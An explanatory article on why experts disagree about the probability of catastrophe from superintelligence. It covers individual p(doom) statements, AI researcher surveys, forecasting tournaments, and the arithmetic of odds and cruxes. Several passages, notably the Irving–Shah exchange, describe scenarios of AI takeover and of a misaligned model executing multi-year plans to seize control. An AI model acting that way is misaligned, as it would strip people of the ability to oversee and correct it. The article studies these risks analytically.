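# Modelling and interpreting expert disagreement about superintelligence

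## What exactly do experts disagree about?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. Nobody has built one, and experts disagree about whether anyone will, how soon, and what would happen next. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from ASI range from near zero to near certainty.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, contrast disagreement about artificial superintelligence (ASI) with climate change, where experts widely agree on the basic facts. That agreement gives decision-makers a direction, although the long struggle over climate policy shows that they may not act on it. Outsiders have no such direction on ASI. Sometimes one side's arguments are plainly bad and an outsider can pick the other. More often, several sides have plausible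 arguments, and the outsider needs a method for forming a belief from conflicting opinions. Baum and colleagues try one method on a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two well-known writers on ASI. Applying any method first requires knowing what each expert is claiming, which is surprisingly hard with ASI.

The estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and many readers saw the insiders' term p(doom) for the first time. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, which is an event that kills every human or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, for instance by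 leaving the survivors with no further say over their own future.

Experts who estimate the risk from AI choose for themselves which outcome to estimate. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's figure is higher, but things could go really badly without human extinction, so the two men may agree despite their different numbers.

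### Degrees of belief, odds and averages

A probability of ASI catastrophe is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects it. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Someone who puts the probability at 20% finds catastrophe about as likely as blindly drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. When asked about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, Hinton called it a not unreasonable estimate but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

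Two people can assign different probabilities to the same outcome without either making an arithmetic mistake, as long as each person's probabilities are consistent with one another. The outcome won't clearly show whose estimate was better, either. If humanity survives, that would be compatible with a 10% risk beforehand, and not very surprising even if the risk had been 50%.

It often helps to turn a probability into odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

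odds = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = odds / (1 + odds).

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back, and 0.25 / 1.25 is 20%. A probability of 10% is odds of about 0.11, 50% is odds of 1, and 70% is odds of about 2.33. Differences near the ends of the scale are easier to see in odds than in percentages. Estimates of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds differ about tenfold. Odds also make it easy to update a belief on new evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

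The mean and the median can also give very different averages for the same answers. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 23.6%. If the most worried expert lowers their answer to 30%, the mean falls by about half, to 11.6%, and the median doesn't change. Answers about ASI often include many low figures and a few very high ones, so a headline figure for "the average expert's" risk may depend heavily on the very high answers or hardly at all, depending on whether the writer used the mean or the median.

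### Whether, when, what kind, and with what effects

Baum and colleagues say experts disagree about whether anyone will build ASI, when, with what design, and with what effects. A single p(doom) combines all of these. In the simplest case, it is the probability that someone builds ASI multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. A person who thinks ASI has a 20% chance of being built, and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it is, has a p(doom) of 10%. So does a person who is certain that ASI will be built and gives catastrophe a 10% chance, even though the two disagree about both probabilities.

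The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is sceptical about whether and when superintelligence will arrive. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI is close to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, without humans steering. He concedes that existing systems improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its own underlying language model. But people set the framework and the objectives in each case. He compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but are still far from making a self-sustaining one. The analogy is suggestive at most, since engineers can inspect, copy and rerun software in ways that chemists cannot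 inspect, copy and rerun cells.

Other well-known claims are conditional and concern design and effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making an AI system do what its builders intend. A person could accept both claims and still have a low p(doom) because she thinks ASI is far off or expects better methods to come first.

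### Where the differences come from

Estimates can differ partly because the speakers have different events in mind. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Including the similarly bad outcomes could raise the estimate a lot. One speaker can also give different figures for different events. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano put an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He then gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year problems with misaligned AI stop people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. The two figures differ in event, period and condition, so they do not conflict.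 Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes both correctly but opens by applying the coin flip to "the next year or so", a period Christiano did not give for it in the words quoted.

Experts also know different things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Klainerman, an outsider writing a month later, had no access to such unpublished results. Marks says that concern at Anthropic generally rises with seniority. This could be because the people with the most information worry most, but it could equally be because worried people were more likely to join early and stay.

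People who pooled all their evidence would still have different models of what causes what. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours about one such dispute, which he and Amodei discussed at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expects some kind of phase shift between human-level and superintelligent systems, and all the available data come from before it. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks while answering factual questions. When the team then trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise more reliably. Irving allowed that this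 may be so but would not rely on it. Amodei could accept the anecdote and blame the failure on a weak model, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

Reed also raised an argument from Rohin Shah, a researcher whom Irving knew at DeepMind. It holds that models will not learn to attempt to take over the world, because developers train them on tasks that last a week, or a month at most, and taking over the world brings no reward in so short a time. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model might need a week to write the plan and a week for each step, and if it can correct its errors as it goes, it could carry out a plan that takes years. Shah and Irving disagree about what such training would produce, even if they agree on every fact about how companies train models today.

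Finally, people who look at the same evidence judge differently how much it shows. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields medallists, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. OpenAI has since announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct and says that they still do not justify the prediction, because in his view the creative core of mathematics lies in inventing concepts. By October, then, he had more evidence in front of him than Tsimerman had in July, much of it favourable to Tsimerman, and it did not move him. (His view of what mathematics is does some of the work here, so this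 is partly a difference of causal model as well.)

The same thing can happen with estimates of catastrophe. Two people might both start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and see the same results over a year. One thinks those results are four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, so her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. The other thinks they are only one and a half times as likely and arrives at about 14%.

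### Three statements from September 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and wrote that AI could kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The estimate is his own, not Anthropic's. In a follow-up, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. The text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "within the next decade", but the summary above it shortens the period to "this decade", which leaves fewer than five years.

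Irving put the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence at about 50%. He repeated the figure first-hand on 3 October in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), adding that he was not claiming precision. He sets no date for the deaths, but says that human actions over a period of two to ten years will decide the outcome. In September, in remarks relayed by Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he had explained how he reached 50%. Years earlier he had settled on a range of 10% to 90% and felt unable to narrow it, because he was so unsure which model of the problem was right. He later decided that the honest thing was to state the middle.

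Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, reportedly wrote that human extinction within a few years looked very likely unless governments regulate AI or the companies slow down together. Asked for a percentage, he reportedly answered 70% within three years, and added that regulation or a slowdown was still quite possible. The figure comes from Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, in Hindi, and Sada El-Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, in Arabic. The two accounts agree, but both are translated reports of social-media posts, so his exact wording is less certain than that of the other two experts.

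| Speaker | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next ten years | none stated | more than 10% |
| Irving | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Williams (reportedly) | human extinction | next three years | no regulation and no coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a minimum, and the actual estimate could be 12% or 60%, so the last column does not show that Williams is seven times as worried as Hubinger. The estimates also can't be rescaled to the same period by simple proportion, because the danger Hubinger describes comes from systems that do not exist yet, and nobody expects it to be spread evenly over the decade.

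The three statements do not contradict one another, since one person could make all of them. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that neither regulation nor a slowdown comes. If neither comes, she puts the chance of extinction at 70% within three years and 80% eventually. If either comes, she puts the chance of eventual extinction at 30%. Her overall probability of extinction is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, which matches Irving's. Her probability for the next ten years is at least 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is more than 10%, as Hubinger says. These inputs are invented, and none of the three men has endorsed them.

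Comparing the three would require asking each the same question, such as how likely AI is to cause the death of every human before the end of 2036, given the laws and agreements he expects. Each would have to give a specific probability instead of a minimum. A second question could ask for the same probability assuming no regulation or slowdown, which would separate each person's fear of the technology from his confidence in political action. It would also help to know how certain each is of his answer, since an estimate of 50% that is the midpoint of a very wide range may change a lot in response to modest evidence.

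## How far apart are the estimates, and how much depends on the question asked?

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking many people the same question. The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, which has run it four times since 2016. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

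The survey's best-known question concerns the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Some respondents got one of two slightly different wordings instead. Across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech technology site gives matching averages from 1,489 answers, in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The project's own announcement, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, confirms the number of respondents. (It also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the same page credits the 2023 round with 2,778.)

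*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 1,321 researchers who got the general question in that 2023 round gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median had doubled in fourteen months, while the mean had risen by about an eighth.

The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion moved. People asked for a small probability tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%, so a median moves in jumps. In 2024, 51% of the answers were 10% or above, so the median only just reached 10%. If another two respondents in every hundred had written 5% instead, it would have fallen below 10%. The 51% covers all three wordings, so the margin for the general question alone may differ a little. The mean is a better guide, and it rose only slightly. Even that rise could reflect a change in who answered, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the rounds.

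### Other groups and other catastrophes

People who work on AI risk give higher figures. In February 2026, people attending a summit on existential security, including leaders of the AI safety community, answered a survey on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question as AI Impacts' was higher still, at 50.5% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

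*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is a Delphi study of 272 international experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, these experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

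| Population | Event | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | none stated | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | none stated | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | extinction or similar disempowerment | none stated | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |
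| MIT Delphi experts | over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | five years | 10% (type of average unstated) | – |

The MIT figure and the researchers' 2024 median are both 10%, but they are for very different outcomes. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand could accept the MIT estimate without contradiction.

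The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has used a threshold between these two. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same specific questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an accurate record on short-range questions. It scores the answers as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. That would be about 800 million deaths, leaving more than seven billion people alive. Bloomberg considers the institute's polling the best attempt it knows of to forecast such things. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", though it found the odds worryingly high.

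For a given period and set of conditions, one person's probabilities have to rise as the death threshold falls, because every extinction kills at least 10% of people, and every event that kills 10% of people kills more than a million. Disempowerment can't be ranked this way, since it need not kill anybody. The gap between the two groups is probably wider than the table suggests, because the safety leaders' 25% covers only the years before 2100, while the researchers' 10% has no time limit.

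LEAP's other forecasts show that the gap between groups also depends on how far ahead they have to look. The survey asked about the longest software task, measured in hours of human expert work, that AI can complete with 80% success. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports nearly identical median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The medians for the year in which AI would manage eight-hour tasks were further apart: 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The agreement on the first question may come partly from everyone having the same starting figure, which forecasters of extinction don't have.

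### Wording

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of its extinction question to randomly selected respondents. One version is general, another adds a limit of 100 years, and a third limits the cause to humans being unable to control advanced AI systems. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But in 2023 the third version drew a median of 10%, against 5% for each of the other two. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this version simply went to more worried researchers. A plausible explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine, though with answers bunched at 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion would be enough to double the median.

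In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's method, Grace infers from the version with the time limit that researchers as a group put the overall risk at 5% or more. If the risk is 5% within a century, it is presumably at least 5% for all time. That inference works for one consistent person, but the result on loss of control shows that the group isn't consistent. Elsewhere in the reply, Grace lists inconsistency across wordings among the survey's real weaknesses.

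Wording has a much larger effect on dates. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), and they gave a 50% chance by 2042. It asked others when every occupation could be automated, and they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every job, and it is hard to see why that would take another 56 years. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that the different definitions and phrasings may each account for part of it.

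In 2023 the gap was wider, with medians of 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as evidence of framing effects. But the review describes the earlier milestone as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a far lower bar than AI Impacts set, and it makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. Quoting 2042 as the date by which researchers expect AI to surpass people is misleading without also quoting 2098. The date a researcher has in mind also matters for estimates of catastrophe, because someone thinking of 2098 may be counting on decades more safety work.

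Reports sometimes omit the wording of the question that experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism, notably from the blogger titotal, the institute restored the question's wording. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched the "rapid" scenario, and the average prediction was 23%. This wording makes it possible to score a vague scenario. But an expert could answer 23% either because she thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will agree progress was rapid, or because she is certain that the evidence will be mixed and about a quarter of her colleagues will call progress rapid. In the second case, she gives almost no chance to a majority calling it rapid.

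Asking researchers what worries them gives different results again. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The share was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio rightly treats these findings as compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and still worry more about something likelier and more immediate.

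The MIT experts' answers also changed with the task. When asked to pick the three of 24 areas of AI risk that most concerned them for the next five years, they spread their votes widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth on this list but twentieth when experts rated severity. The study suggests that some risks may be more on people's minds, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. The two rankings also came partly from different people, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top concerns from all 24.

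### Does 5% mean 5%?

Most AI researchers have little practice in stating small probabilities. A researcher who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might write 5% to mean "unlikely", when one in a million would be closer to what they believe. Grace takes this worry seriously because of a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues. They showed a group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format.

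Grace doubts that the same thing explains her survey's results. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. If 5% really stands for a tiny probability, then 10% and 50% should too, since otherwise the distribution would have a strange gap between the tiny probabilities and the large ones. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If the 5% were a mistake that people noticed on reflection, their figures should be lower.

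These are good reasons to think that the median isn't a rounding error. They don't show that the usual format captures people's beliefs better than the lightning format does, and Grace leaves that open. She grants that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median or the mean, but it matters a good deal when measuring how far apart researchers are, because someone at 1% and someone at one in a million disagree by a factor of ten thousand.

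### Who gets the question, and who answers it

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. (The "may" is in the line under the headline; the headline itself has no doubts.)

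The news headlines went further than the question, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster. She rejects the claim that worried people were more likely to take the survey and so inflated the result. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants and sent many reminders so that less enthusiastic people would answer too. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so hardly anyone can have quit because it mentioned extinction. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the corrected median would still be 5%.

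Her best evidence comes from the researchers with the least interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked all respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety specialists made up roughly a tenth of the sample at most. The 5% median therefore does not come from a small group of people already worried about AI.

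This doesn't account for the people who never replied, who made up 85% of those invited in 2023 and about 90% in 2024. Researchers who find all such speculation silly may delete the email, and the answers of other uninterested researchers can't stand in for theirs. Suppose that only 30% of the nonrespondents in 2024 would have given a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who answered. The share among everyone invited would then be about 32%, and the median would be well below 10%. The 30% is invented, but the survey can't rule it out. Grace reports that in 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only a dozen or so used it, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. She suggests that a better test would be to pay some invitees far more than the usual $50 and see whether the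 answers change.

Where AI Impacts could compare respondents with non-respondents, the differences were modest and pointed in different directions. In 2023, women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less often, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so their lower participation reduces the overall median. The review of forecasting methods warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less at the six venues. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

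The choice of whom to ask has a much larger effect than any of this. The Harvard audience's mean was three times that of the 2023 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* names self-selection as one likely reason, since people who come to an evening event about AI and extinction are already interested in the subject. It also lists the Harvard question's added remark about AI development being "unimpeded", its use of ranges instead of a written number, and the more than two years of rapid progress between the surveys. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, no one can say how much each difference contributed.

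Video interviews with insiders have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that an absurdly high number. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. The interviews are therefore useful for learning why these people worry, but not for estimating how common the worry is.

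### What an average hides

A single average of the 2023 answers, whether 5% or 16.2%, doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. This means at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and about one in twenty answered 70% or more.

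We can read the 2024 figures the same way. About 49% of researchers answered below 10%, 25% answered from 10% up to 25%, and 26% answered 25% or more. If the lowest group averaged 3% and the middle group 14%, together they would contribute about 5 percentage points to the overall mean of 18.2%. The most worried quarter would contribute the other 13, so their average would have to be about 51%. The averages for the lower groups are guesses, but any plausible guesses give a similar result. Rather few of the researchers hold a view close to the mean of 18%.

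How far apart the estimates look also depends on the scale used to plot them. Half of the 2023 answers lie between 0% and 5%, so even a twentyfold difference among them is hard to see on an ordinary axis from 0% to 100%. Kauk therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which 0.1% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%, to make the disagreement among people with low estimates visible.

This scale also has drawbacks. It cannot show zero, because repeatedly dividing 1% by ten never reaches zero, and Kauk plots every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom edge. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is impossible therefore appears at the same point as one who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. The scale also places 50% and 90% close together, although the odds are 1 to 1 at 50% and 9 to 1 at 90%. A logarithmic scale of odds would treat high and low probabilities symmetrically, but it cannot show 0% or 100%.

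Kauk's main experiment shows that two groups can have the same median answer but differ greatly in how much their members agree. He put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the median among researchers in 2024. But the middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and they varied a fifth as much as the answers of the 2023 researchers. The models' agreement is no evidence that 10% is correct, because their training data probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

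## Why do informed people still disagree after discussing it?

People answer surveys alone, and some of them have never heard the other side's best arguments, so part of the spread in their estimates might disappear if they talked to one another. Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree, even if they have seen different evidence, when they start from the same probabilities and all know one another's current estimates and rationality. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, it is doubtful that people start from the same probabilities. If they don't, they can share everything they know and still disagree.

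### Four months of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, to test how far discussion reduces disagreement. The tournament's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and deliberation about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had an incentive to share good arguments.

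*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or biological threats. The two groups' forecasts of near-term AI progress were often closer. For example, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had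 resolved by mid-2025.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

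Misjudging the other participants suggests some bias. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because a person who thinks the danger comes from systems not yet built should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The lack of feedback affects both sides, since neither a superforecaster who is far too calm about 2100 nor an expert who is far too worried will find out soon.

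Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation, that the participants hadn't discussed AI enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of exchanges while also considering a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another, Damien Laird, saw discussion within the teams decline as the tournament went on.

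### Eight weeks on AI alone

To address these objections, the institute ran a follow-up with 22 participants in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for reasoning well and working well with others. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers looked for them first by asking the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then by searching more widely.

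Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than most people's p(doom), because humanity could lose all control over its future without meeting it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partway through because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely than a catastrophe of this kind.

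The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Before it began, the organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue at length for taking advanced AI seriously. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a UK government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position.

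| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six members of that group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, a response that had picked up after GPT-4 came out that spring. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, so the median rose slightly while the mean fell. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article on the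 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The participants don't seem to have misunderstood one another. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. However, the concerned group's first argument was that survival requires many things to go right, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that this was missing from the sceptics' account of the concerned position. The survey asked for only three arguments per side, so the sceptics may have known this argument but ranked it below their top three.

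Scholars in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration report more change in beliefs, though people seldom switched sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some described running studies together and using the results to learn under what conditions each side's theory held. The AI participants had no such results, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle their question.

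### How a crux works

The participants could still look for events by 2030 that would tell them something about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would change someone's probability of catastrophe. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

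The law of total probability connects a crux to the main forecast. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

A person's present estimate of the probability of catastrophe is the average of the two estimates she would have after learning whether the crux event happens, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for the probability of catastrophe, P(U), the probability of the crux event, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if that event happens, P(U if C). They then used the formula to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen. Some answers are inconsistent with the formula. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1%, the crux event at 50%, and catastrophe after that event at 5% would need a negative probability of catastrophe without the event. The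 researchers discarded thirteen incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

Suppose person A gives catastrophe a 20% chance and C a 50% chance, while person B gives them 1% and 10%.

| | Now | If C happens | If C does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability of catastrophe | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| B's probability of catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 25 | 9.4 |
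| Ratio | 20 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

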